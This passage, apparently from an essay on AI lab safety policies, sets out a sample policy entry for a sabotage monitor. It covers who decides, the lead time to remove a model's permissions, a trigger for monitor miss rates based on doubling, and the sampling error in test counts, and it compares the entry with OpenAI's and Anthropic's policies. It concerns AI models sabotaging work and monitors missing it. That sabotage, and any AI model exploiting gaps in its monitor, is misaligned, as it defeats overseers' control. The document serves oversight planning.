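| Decider | The head of security, who has no part in developing models, acts within a day. The chief executive may overrule the decision only in writing, and the evaluators may publish the reasons. |
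| Lead time | One day to remove permissions. Five months to finish the replacement monitor, on which six engineers are already working. |

The trigger comes from the rule for quantities that double. The assumption fails at 100 misses in 1,000. If misses could double in six months, the company must act at 50, because they could double once during the month between tests and the five months needed to build the replacement. If the replacement took 11 months, misses could double twice, so the trigger would have to be 25.

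The count will also vary by chance. If the true miss rate is 5%, a test of 1,000 runs would usually find between 36 and 64 misses. The head of security could remove the permissions at once, since that is easy to undo, and order a second test of 4,000 runs before moving more engineers to the replacement. The larger test would usually measure a rate between 4.3% and 5.7%.

A critic could object to almost every part of this entry, arguing perhaps that 90% is too low, that staged sabotage is too easy to catch, or that six engineers can't build a monitor in five months. A critic could make none of these objections to OpenAI's own sentence. The entry also doesn't predict when a model will reach 0.70 or which monitoring method will work by then, so it avoids the guesses that opponents of detailed plans object to most. It is fewer than 200 words long, so ten like it, one for each of a company's most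 important assumptions, would be far shorter than Anthropic's current 21-page policy.
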